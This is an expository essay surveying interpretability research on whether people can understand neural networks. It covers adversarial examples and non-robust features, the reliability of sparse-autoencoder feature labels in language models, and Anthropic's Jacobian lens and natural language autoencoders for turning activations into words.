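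Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement than these results suggest. When people chose from 48 labels, they matched the network on about 10% of images, compared with 2% by chance. In a new experiment, all four choices suited the image's obvious features. For a bright orange curve that the network had labelled a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For newly generated images of static, agreement was no better than chance. People had mostly been making sensible guesses from colours and simple shapes, which doesn't require knowing which features the network used.

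Most of these images also have patterns that people can see, unlike those in the mislabelling experiment. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, and suggested that the limits of eyesight, rather than people's concepts of animals, might explain this. Dujmović and colleagues objected that networks also make strange errors after obvious changes, such as changes in colour or pose. Poor eyesight is probably only part of the explanation, because the noise added to the panda still looks like noise when it is magnified enough to see.

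People matched labels to the static images more accurately in later trials, and Zhou and Firestone suggested that training could improve this skill. However, all eight images stayed on the screen while the eight labels appeared one at a time, so people may have improved just by ruling out images they had already chosen. Longer training with feedback, followed by a test on new images, would test the fluency view much better.

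### Real patterns or artefacts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) accepts that non-robust features are predictive and asks what else people would need to know before relying on them in science. The riddle in the title comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman answered that people should prefer "green" because they have long used it to make successful predictions.

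People have no such record with non-robust features, yet these features predict well. If scientists accepted only concepts with a long history, they might reject real discoveries. But predictive success alone is not enough reason to accept a concept. Lens flare, for example, is a set of bright patches that appear in a photograph when light bounces inside the lens. The patches are good evidence of a bright light nearby, but an astronomer who recorded them as new stars would be wrong. People can correct for lens flare, or use it, because they know how lenses produce it.

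Buckner argues that researchers need a comparable theory of artefacts for neural networks. It would help them separate real patterns that humans cannot perceive from patterns that the networks' processing creates. This matters most for scientific models that succeed by using features humans cannot perceive, because researchers may have no independent way to check their answers.

The *Distill* experiments are a first step towards such a theory. A pattern that misleads one network but no others, like those Nakkiran constructed, is probably an artefact of that network. If a pattern misleads several networks, that is weaker evidence that it is not an artefact, because networks with similar designs may share artefacts, just as many different cameras produce lens flare.

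Researchers are still proposing explanations for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. A tiny change to an image might then slightly disturb many overlapping features at once, with a large combined effect. If so, some apparently unfamiliar features could be interference between ordinary ones. This explanation would also have to account for what networks learn from the mislabelled images. Perhaps features overlap in similar ways in networks trained on similar data.

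It is unclear how far either kind of feature persists in current vision models. The four classifiers in which Schubert and colleagues found individual detectors date from 2016 or earlier, and the main recent evidence for such detectors comes from mice. Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, examined more than 150 models and found that the more advanced ones rely more on low frequencies. Newer models may therefore depend less on fine detail that people overlook. But a model that relies on low frequencies can still be easy to mislead, so the finding does not show that non-robust features are disappearing.

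### Why only one became easy to use

"High-low frequency detector" is a useful name because it describes the pattern to look for. A researcher can show a newcomer a few pictures, explain the units in one sentence, and ask which parts of a new photograph should activate them. "Non-robust feature" names a whole category, defined by how its members fail under attack, rather than a particular pattern that somebody could learn to recognise.

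Researchers can also trace high-low frequency detectors back to units for fine and smooth textures, and forward to units for object boundaries. These connections provide several separate places to check whether the detectors are labeled correctly. The evidence for non-robust features mostly concerns what whole networks learn from altered images. It shows that useful patterns exist, but not which units detect them or how later layers combine them.

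High-low frequency detectors are easier still to understand because anyone can see where a sharp texture meets a blurred one. But understanding a feature can't require seeing it. Nobody sees the waves in the adding network's weights, and researchers understood them because they had a short description from which they could work out new consequences. High-low frequency detectors have such a description, made entirely of familiar parts, but individual non-robust features do not have one yet. Some may be like the invented example with 3,072 numbers, where the principle is simple but the feature itself is a long list of tiny differences.

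The general theory of non-robust features is much easier to use than the features themselves. Ilyas and colleagues could reason from it that a network should learn real classes from mislabelled images, and that the networks best at this should be the most vulnerable to attacks designed for other networks. This meets de Regt's requirement that people can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. But to find out which faint pattern will make a network classify a particular panda as a gibbon, people still have to run the network.

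Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of a model cannot be both faithful and meaningful to humans while the model relies on non-robust features. That is too strong if people might find better descriptions or learn to use new ones. They propose changing the training so that networks favour features people can recognise. This might make a network easier to explain, but it can also reduce accuracy because the network gives up useful features.

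## Familiar labels on language-model features

Nobody has names for individual non-robust features. In large language models, by contrast, researchers' tools find millions of candidate features, and another model can write a familiar-looking label for each one. Many of these labels predict much less than they appear to, so a complete set may not amount to understanding the model, even if understanding means reducing things to concepts people already have.

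### Millions of entries from Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Anthropic had previously tried the method on a one-layer network. The researchers trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, usually called "features". On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token.

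To label an entry, the researchers read the passages that activated it most strongly. For one entry, nearly all of these passages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. They then gave another model, Claude 3 Opus, about 1,000 examples of text that activated the entry and asked it to rate how well each fitted the label. Text that activated the entry strongly fitted the label well, while text that activated it weakly was less specific and included mentions of other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers reported this check for four entries, which they had chosen because their meanings seemed straightforward.

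The ratings measure whether the bridge is present when the entry is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to test whether the entry is active whenever the bridge is present, which the ratings don't measure. As a basic check, they gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, and the entry was the most active each time.

The researchers also steered the model by holding an entry at a chosen strength while it wrote. With the bridge entry at ten times its usual maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another entry responded to errors in computer code. When the researchers raised it on correct code, the model produced a false error message, and when they lowered it on faulty code, the model predicted what the code would have produced without the bug. These effects support the labels, which the researchers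 had based only on what activates the entries. But the bridge entry was set far above its normal range, so that experiment doesn't show how much the entry contributes to ordinary answers.

Templeton and colleagues examined only a tiny share of the entries this closely. They scored a random sample of 100 automatically, about one in 10,000 entries in even the smallest dictionary, and inspected 50 by hand. They found the sampled entries easier to interpret on average than the model's neurons. The dictionaries were also incomplete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They thought their dictionaries were probably "orders of magnitude short" of containing every feature.

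### Coffee and coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model. It used public dictionaries with about 32,000 entries for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels written by another language model. Many labels matched how their entries behaved. An entry labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Strengthening an entry for regret and mourning made the model's stories sad even when the opening was cheerful.

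Other labels failed when the researchers tried a few well-chosen words:

| Label (shortened) | What activated the entry |
|---|---|
| Coffee | "Coffee shop", but also "coffin" |
| Morocco | "Morocco", but also "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Any "exposure", including in photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | "Cup of poison", but not "coffee" alone |
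| Climate change | About 97% of all tokens |

Ronge and colleagues confirmed the coffin result by suppressing the "coffee" entry and asking the model to continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unaltered model wrote about a coffin, while the altered one used words such as "casket". The entry therefore affects words containing the token "coff", whatever they mean.

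An ordinary check of the label could easily miss this. Suppose coffee activates the entry 100 times as often as coffins do. Someone who reads 50 random passages that activate it has about a 60% chance of seeing no mention of coffins. The label "coffee" would also be right about 99% of the time, even though it leaves out coffins.

Labels can also suggest distinctions that the features don't make. One layer had five coffee features, with labels such as "coffee culture" and "coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues chose ten phrases to suit each label, but only two of the five features responded more strongly than the others to their own phrases. Steering could also be unpredictable. Slightly strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only when the researchers doubled the strength.

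Because these are selected examples, they don't show how often labels fail. The entries themselves may also be easy to understand even though their labels are wrong. Anyone who relabels the "coffee" entry as "the token 'coff'" can predict its response to both coffee and coffins. Defenders of the method can fairly reply, as some Anthropic researchers have, that automatic labels are only hypotheses. But most of the work still remains, because somebody has to test millions of these hypotheses.

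### Splitting and absorption

Correcting a label's wording is not always enough, because the dictionary may divide a concept in a misleading way. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco entry in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest, a pattern called feature splitting. Splitting can be useful, since the narrower entries may pick out real differences, but nobody can tell from one dictionary how many San Francisco concepts the model has.

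Splitting can also hide a simpler structure. A model might represent colour and shape separately, with three colours and three shapes. Six dictionary entries would be enough to describe it, but a larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination. "Red square" would be an accurate label for its entry, but someone who read all nine labels might not realise that the model represents colour and shape separately.

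Feature absorption is harder to notice. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of an entry for tokens that start with S, which might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. This happens because training rewards the autoencoder for using few entries at a time. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for words starting with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but if the "short" entry also contains the S information, the dictionary can reproduce the activation equally well while the S entry stays inactive. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses such a case in the model Gemma-2-2B.

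Someone who trusted the label "starts with S" would wrongly expect the entry to respond to "short" and the model to lose track of that word's first letter if they deleted the entry. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports that an absorbing entry can carry the letter information that the model uses. None of the dictionaries in that study identified first letters as well as a linear probe did, and adjusting the training settings reduced absorption without eliminating it.

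### Good labels for random networks

A label can be accurate even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A separate language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each label to judge whether the words marked in other passages were the ones that activated the feature.

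The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model but were further apart for small models. In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's input with new random noise every time the word appeared, and the labels did little better than chance.

One likely explanation is that random weights scramble words without erasing the differences between them. The word "Tuesday" still produces a recognisable pattern, so a dictionary can find an entry for it even though the network has learned nothing about days. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained networks, entries in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract properties. The researchers therefore concluded that the scoring method was inadequate, but did not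 deny that dictionaries find meaningful features in trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the dictionary instead. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of sparse autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the fourth 43%. A dictionary can therefore reproduce activations fairly well even when most of its entries are wrong.

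They then trained dictionaries on real language models while restricting parts of them to random values, or close to them. The restricted dictionaries did almost as well as ordinary ones on three standard tests:

| Test | Restricted | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations from labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying a concept, such as sentiment, from a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

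In the editing test, for example, researchers try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

These results are less damning than they first appear. The most successful restricted dictionaries had to keep each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. A direction can meet that condition and still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to the starting point, so these dictionaries had room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6, although the dictionaries remained nearly as good at identifying concepts. They call their findings a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. The editing test is also weak evidence about labels, because a training procedure chooses which entries to change. A person choosing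 entries by their labels might do much worse.

### What examples leave open

Philosophers identified some of these problems earlier, in work on image classifiers. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that a set of examples does not settle which concept a network has learned. A network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane, and photographs of planes fit both descriptions. Räz connects this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that pointing at examples never fully fixes what a word refers to. Passages about coffee similarly fit both "coffee" and "the token 'coff'", so separating the two labels requires a different kind of passage, such as one about a coffin.

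Räz also draws on Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection, which is that choosing the best explanation from a list is no use if the right one isn't on it. A language model that writes labels will probably favour phrases that people already use, so it may give an unfamiliar feature the nearest familiar name.

Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses, and testing them on artificial data in which researchers have labelled the intermediate concepts themselves. Agreement between methods is reassuring only if they would fail in different ways. Labelling a feature using a collection of text and then scoring the label on more of the same text is a weak safeguard, since coffins will be rare in both samples. But Quine's argument applies to human language too, and people still understand one another well enough. Researchers only have to rule out alternative labels that would lead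 to different predictions in cases they care about.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or changing it disrupts the concept's role in the network's predictions. This is a higher standard than matching examples. Freiesleben mainly disputes the belief that single neurons store human concepts. In one well-known study of image classifiers, researchers counted a unit as a concept detector if the region that activated it overlapped by just 4% with the region people had marked for that concept. They matched as many as 37 units in one network to "airplane". In follow-up work, removing units reduced performance on the affected classes by only about 8% on average.

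Some entries in language-model dictionaries do better on this standard. For example, there is some evidence that the Golden Gate Bridge entry meets both conditions. Entries from random networks can meet only the first, because a random network makes no useful predictions to disrupt. The "coffee" entry seems to meet both conditions for the token "coff", but not for the concept of coffee.

Freiesleben also argues that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, where a human concept is one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. People can reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, so it must have learned some general patterns, and adversarial examples suggest that people don't use all of these patterns. A non-human concept can become a human one, as "smartphone" has within the past century, so it is closer to an unfamiliar feature than to an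 alien concept in the strict sense. Freiesleben speculates that more non-human concepts than human ones are useful for prediction. If so, a procedure that gives every feature a familiar label will mislabel many of them.

### Directions and meanings

Understanding a model by labelling all its features depends on two separate claims being true. The first is that features are directions in the model's activations, and that everything the model computes can be described in terms of them. The second is that each direction has a meaning people can recognise without knowing the rest of the computation. Some researchers call the two claims together the strong feature hypothesis. There is good evidence that many features are directions, such as "mine at D4" in Othello-GPT, but this finding is much weaker than either claim.

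A feature could be a single direction in a language model without having a meaning familiar to humans. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a model might keep a similar counter in a single direction. The passages that activated it might have nothing obvious in common, so it would make sense only to someone who knew what procedure the model was carrying out. A feature with a familiar meaning can also take a more complex form than a single direction. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its count of the characters in a line as a curve through six dimensions.

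Some knowledge may have no feature of its own. A chess program could always move knights correctly through the combined effect of many small parts, none of which represents the rule. Even when a feature has a clear meaning, its label may not explain how the model recognises what the label names. A feature for Arabic text might detect only the alphabet, or it might also depend on grammar, and people would have to trace its inputs to find out which.

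### How much activity remains unexplained

Researchers often judge a dictionary by how much of the variation in a model's activations it reproduces. Templeton and colleagues reported at least 65% for Sonnet. Later figures are often far higher, but Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these later figures can be very misleading.

Many language models produce a few enormous activation values that depend little on the text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, these values put all but about 0.11% of the variation along a single direction. Most of the information about the text should be in that remaining 0.11%. Dictionaries for this model missed 33% of the remainder but still reproduced 99.96% of the total variation, because the remainder is so small. Across the models that Delisle and Tan tested, ordinary dictionaries missed 12% to 33% of this remaining variation.

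The entries that seemed most important were also the least stable. Delisle and Tan ranked entries by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. This happens because many combinations of entries can produce the one dominant direction. A label for such an entry may therefore describe something that arose by chance in one training run.

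Delisle and Tan fixed much of this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. Between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 entries then recurred in the affected models. The missing share in Qwen fell by about a third, to roughly 22%. Across whole dictionaries, only 44 to 68% of entries recurred.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear calculation from the original activation predicts about half of a dictionary's error. The unpredictable part contains fewer features that the dictionary has yet to learn than the predictable part does, so adding entries may do little to reduce it. Shi and colleagues warn against treating different estimates of this "dark matter" as interchangeable. These percentages also don't measure how much people understand, because activity counts as explained if the dictionary reproduces it, even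 if the entries have wrong labels or none. The share that people understand must be lower, and there is no good estimate of it.

### What a label has to do

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a scale that runs from saying it is present in the activations to explaining the network's computation. A label based on examples belongs near the bottom. To move it up, people have to use it to make predictions that could turn out wrong.

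To test the label "coffee", researchers should first predict which new passages will activate the feature. The passages should include "espresso", which is close in meaning, and "coffin", which is close only in spelling. Researchers should then predict the effect of removing the feature at its normal strength. If the label is right, the model should get worse at writing about coffee, but its sentences about funerals should stay the same. The label should also predict more than the labels that the same procedure produces for a network with random weights.

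Passing these tests would show that people understand what one entry responds to and what it does. To meet de Regt's standard for a larger part of the model, they would also need to know how its features combine, which a dictionary of labels does not show. Gurnee and colleagues had this kind of knowledge when they used one attention head in Haiku to predict others.

The coffin case counts against the assumption that recognising a familiar concept in a few examples is enough to understand a feature. It does not show that people can understand a model without familiar concepts. A defender of the familiarity view can accept the case, because a wrong label does not reduce anything to familiar concepts, and the description "the token 'coff'" is itself made of familiar parts.

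## Translating a language model's activations into words

A sparse autoencoder finds features in a model's activations, which someone then labels. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 translate an activation directly into words, one as a ranked list of tokens and the other as a written description. Because both methods can only output language, readable output is weak evidence about what the model represents. Stronger evidence comes from changing the activation in the way the words suggest and checking whether the model's answers change to match.

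### From a small change to a list of words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to output that token, immediately or later in the text.

A very small change to an activation passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer's activations, at the same position in the text and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of changed and affected numbers. The effects depend on the passage. In a question about how many legs a spider has, a small push towards "spider" might also make "eight" more likely, but in a story about a dusty attic it probably wouldn't. The researchers therefore averaged the tables over 1,000 passages of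 ordinary text, which keeps the effects that many contexts share and weakens the others.

Let *J* be the averaged table for one layer, *h* an activation at that layer, and *u* the list of numbers that the model uses in its last step to score a particular token. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens gives that token the score

*u* · (*Jh*).

Researchers sort the tokens by score and read the ones at the top. For instance, when Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 in later layers, and finally the answer, 49.

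Each token has its own direction in the model's activations, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so combining unlimited J-lens vectors could probably produce any activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. An activation's J-space component is the sum of this kind that matches it most closely, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

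The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a neuroscience theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The comparison with consciousness is controversial, but the experiments on what words can express do not depend on it.

### Spiders, ants and France

The words the lens shows might only reflect a computation that happens elsewhere. To test this, the researchers measured how far an activation extended along the J-lens vectors for two tokens, swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. Partway through the computation, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6.

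They repeated this on 50 questions that each had one unspoken step. The swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model does seem to identify the animal first and then use it, because swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the animal swap worked only because the "spider" vector already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

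A single swap can change several kinds of answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when "France" was swapped for "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. Swaps worked best for countries, succeeding 42 times out of 48, while swaps of number words never worked at normal strength. Across countries, number words, months and animals, 76 of 192 swaps worked. Most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly present in the lens.

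Outside experts commented on the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned. One of them, Neel Nanda, and two students tried to repeat the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the results for translation between languages and for spelling mistakes, but not those for poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thinks this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the step. This could be because vectors such as those for France and Paris shared a general "Frenchness" and the questions were too easy to need two steps. Nanda still finds the original evidence convincing, partly because of the difference in timing.

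### What the model does without the words

The lens also helps show which tasks use these words. The researchers gave Sonnet a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then said the language was French when asked to name it, and its answer for a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence.

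Line breaks gave a similar result. While Sonnet was continuing text of limited width, no numbers appeared near the top of the lens's output, and swapping numbers did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model needs a character count in both cases, but when it breaks lines, it seems to use a form of the count that the lens doesn't detect. That form may resemble the curve researchers found in Haiku.

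The researchers then removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was likely to output next. Sonnet still wrote fluently, and it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. On questions that required an unspoken step, its accuracy fell almost to zero when they used the widest range of layers. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Sonnet did much better at mathematics when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, which is consistent with written steps replacing some of the lost unspoken ones.

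The procedure removed ten vectors, but about 25 are typically active, so Anthropic's summary slightly overstates the result when it describes this as deleting the J-space entirely. Some of the abilities that survived may depend on the weaker vectors that remained.

### How a small part can do much of the work

According to Anthropic, the J-space can hold a few dozen concepts at once and makes up less than 10% of the model's internal activity.

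One way to estimate how many ideas the J-space holds is to count the J-lens vectors that improve the match to an activation more than random directions would. The median is about 25, but several vectors may belong to one idea. For example, after Sonnet had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the list contained unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present across all layers, and one or two in any single layer. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache therefore suggest that the J-space holds fewer than 25 ideas.

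The second figure, share of variance, measures how much of the variation in the activations a component reproduces. For whole activations, the J-space's share is never more than 10% above what random directions achieve. To measure the share for individual concepts, the researchers asked the model to "Tell me about" a concept, recorded the model's activation, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the resulting vector's variance. Since variance is proportional to the square of length, this component is about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

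They then tested each part separately, after scaling the changes to the same size. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. A swap counted as successful if the new item was among the model's top five outputs. In the other, the model answered questions that required an unspoken step, and a swap counted as successful only if the new answer was the model's top output.

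| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Everything outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| The same, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row matters because a change outside the J-space can affect the J-space in later layers. Once the researchers prevented this, the larger part of the vector had almost no effect on either task.

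A component's share of variance therefore measures its size, which can differ greatly from how much the model relies on it. Likewise, the dominant direction in Qwen-2.5-7B was huge but probably carried little information about the text. In Sonnet, the small component is especially well placed to affect later computation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the next block of neurons amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions.

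### What the other nine-tenths could be

Some of the more than 90% of the model's activity that lies outside the J-space clearly concerns things for which people have concepts. The researchers trained probes for properties such as verb tense and removed the J-space component from them. The results showed that Sonnet represented the past tense without the word for it. Sentences in the past tense still moved the tense probe by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

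The opposite also happened when the researchers showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine the code was Python. The word "python" rose in the lens, but the probe for Python code hardly moved. The lens can therefore show a concept the model has been told to consider, even when the text does not contain it.

They also compared the J-space with entries from sparse autoencoders. After excluding entries that mainly trigger a particular next token, they found that at most about 15% were closely aligned with the J-space, depending on the layer. The entries outside it were mostly about grammar and bookkeeping. One responded to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another to the variable in a loop that counts down. No single word names these properties, but people can describe them in a short phrase using familiar concepts. The labels came from automatic interpretation,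 though, so they may well make some entries seem more familiar than they are.

These results do not put an upper limit on the amount of unfamiliar content. Nobody has cataloged everything outside the J-space, and an unfamiliar feature there could be important for a task these experiments did not include. The shares also cannot show that such features are common.

What the lens can show also depends on Claude's vocabulary, so it misses some ordinary concepts. "Blackmail" is more than one token, for example, and the lens shows only "black". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built a variant called the template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words of any length. They collected passages that each stop just before a given word would appear, averaged the model's activations at that point, and compared the result with the average for other words. The template lens could show "blackmail" and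 "photosynthesis". Replacing its vector for Tchaikovsky with its vector for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The vectors for the first tokens of the composers' names could not produce this change.

### Descriptions that another model must decode

A list of words also leaves out how the words relate to each other. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could describe a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by explaining activations in whole passages of text.

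Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* describes a method that uses two language models. The first, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. According to the paper, the second step is needed because nobody knows beforehand what an activation encodes, so there is no correct description to compare with. The researchers instead score a description by how accurately the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from it, and they train the two models together to improve this score. A sparse autoencoder also reconstructs activations, but from a short list of dictionary entries instead of text.

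Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and become more informative during training. This is encouraging because the training directly rewards only reconstruction, not how informative a description is to people. But a description can lead to a good reconstruction and still be partly false. Suppose an activation represents a spider and the description is "a spider in a barn". If the reconstructor has learned to ignore the barn, the false detail doesn't make the reconstruction worse. The two models could also develop a code in which the verbaliser adds a barn whenever the sentence is in the past tense. The barn would then help the reconstructor but mislead a human reader.

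Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn about this second problem in particular, because a reconstructor that learns alongside the verbaliser can adapt to the verbaliser's inventions. They built an alternative, the oracle lens, which trains the reconstructor first and then freezes it. The reconstructor turns each phrase into a fixed direction, and the activation has to be approximately a sum of these directions. They expect fewer inventions from this design, but its reconstructions are considerably less accurate than those of natural language autoencoders. In tests on Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens reproduced 31% of the variance on average, after a rescaling that stops the largest directions from dominating. Most of its phrases were predictions of upcoming text, although at punctuation marks and similar places they were often comments on the situation instead.

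Descriptions of a model's activations can be hard to check. In one conversation, a user wrote in English, late at night, about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. The natural language autoencoder's output indicated that the model had represented the user as Russian from the start, before the word "vodka". The Jacobian lens showed no words connected with Russia at those early positions. The autoencoder may have detected something that single tokens express badly, or it may have produced a false explanation that fit the reply.

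In that comparison, the researchers treated the autoencoder's account as correct and penalized the lens for missing it. They acknowledge that this standard may be unreliable, and Nanda does not trust natural language autoencoders enough to accept their accounts as true. To settle the question, someone would have to remove the supposed Russian representation at the early positions and check whether the model still answered in Russian.

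In an informal experiment, one reader of the work added known concepts to the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using only the part of each concept vector outside the J-space. The model never named the concept when asked what it had noticed, but a natural language autoencoder named it almost every time. If this result holds up, words can describe much more of a model's activity than the J-space contains. But all the concepts already had names, so the experiment could not show what the autoencoder does with a concept that has none.

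### Whether the words belong to the model

The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of tokens for any activation, whatever the activation represents. In the first third of Sonnet's layers, the lists are mostly noise. Different methods can also produce different words for the same activation. On a question about the colour of a planet, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens, an older method trained to predict the model's final output, showed "red" much earlier and crowded out "Mars". The researchers preferred the Jacobian lens partly because swapping words along its vectors changed the model's answers more often. This is a good reason, and it again relies on interventions rather than on how sensible the lists look.

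The interventions are also biased towards familiar content, because the researchers chose questions with an intermediate step that they already knew and that a single token could name, such as a spider or a country. They could then swap that step for another and check whether the answer changed to the right one. If the model had used an unfamiliar feature, they would have had no word to swap and no expected answer to check. The success rates therefore apply to reasoning that people can already follow in words, and nobody knows what share of the model's reasoning is like that.

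Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, argue in their commentary that the lens picks out directions by their influence on later output, so it is not very surprising that these directions also have large effects inside the model. They also doubt that the model's own representations correspond neatly to tokens. The vocabulary may have separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", where the model has one concept. It may have no token for a dog as the one acting rather than the one acted on.

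There is some evidence for such a mismatch. In the early part of the range where the lens works, the network amplifies the best-aligned sparse-autoencoder entries even more than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues take this as a sign that these entries may be closer to the directions the model uses. A mismatch could also explain why the number words failed, since a model might represent small numbers in a form that one direction per number can't capture. The researchers could not tell whether this was the reason or whether the model handles such numbers outside the J-space.

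Nanda's replication suggests that what the lens can find depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that each contain a whole phrase. At the ends of ambiguous sentences, such as the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean". When Nanda and two students pushed the activations away from these tokens, Qwen more often missed the joke and discussed the nutritional value of eggs. The result is preliminary, because they chose the examples by hand and simply removing the tokens had little effect. But if it holds, the lens found a step in Qwen's processing that it could have missed in a model with only English tokens, even if that model took the same step.

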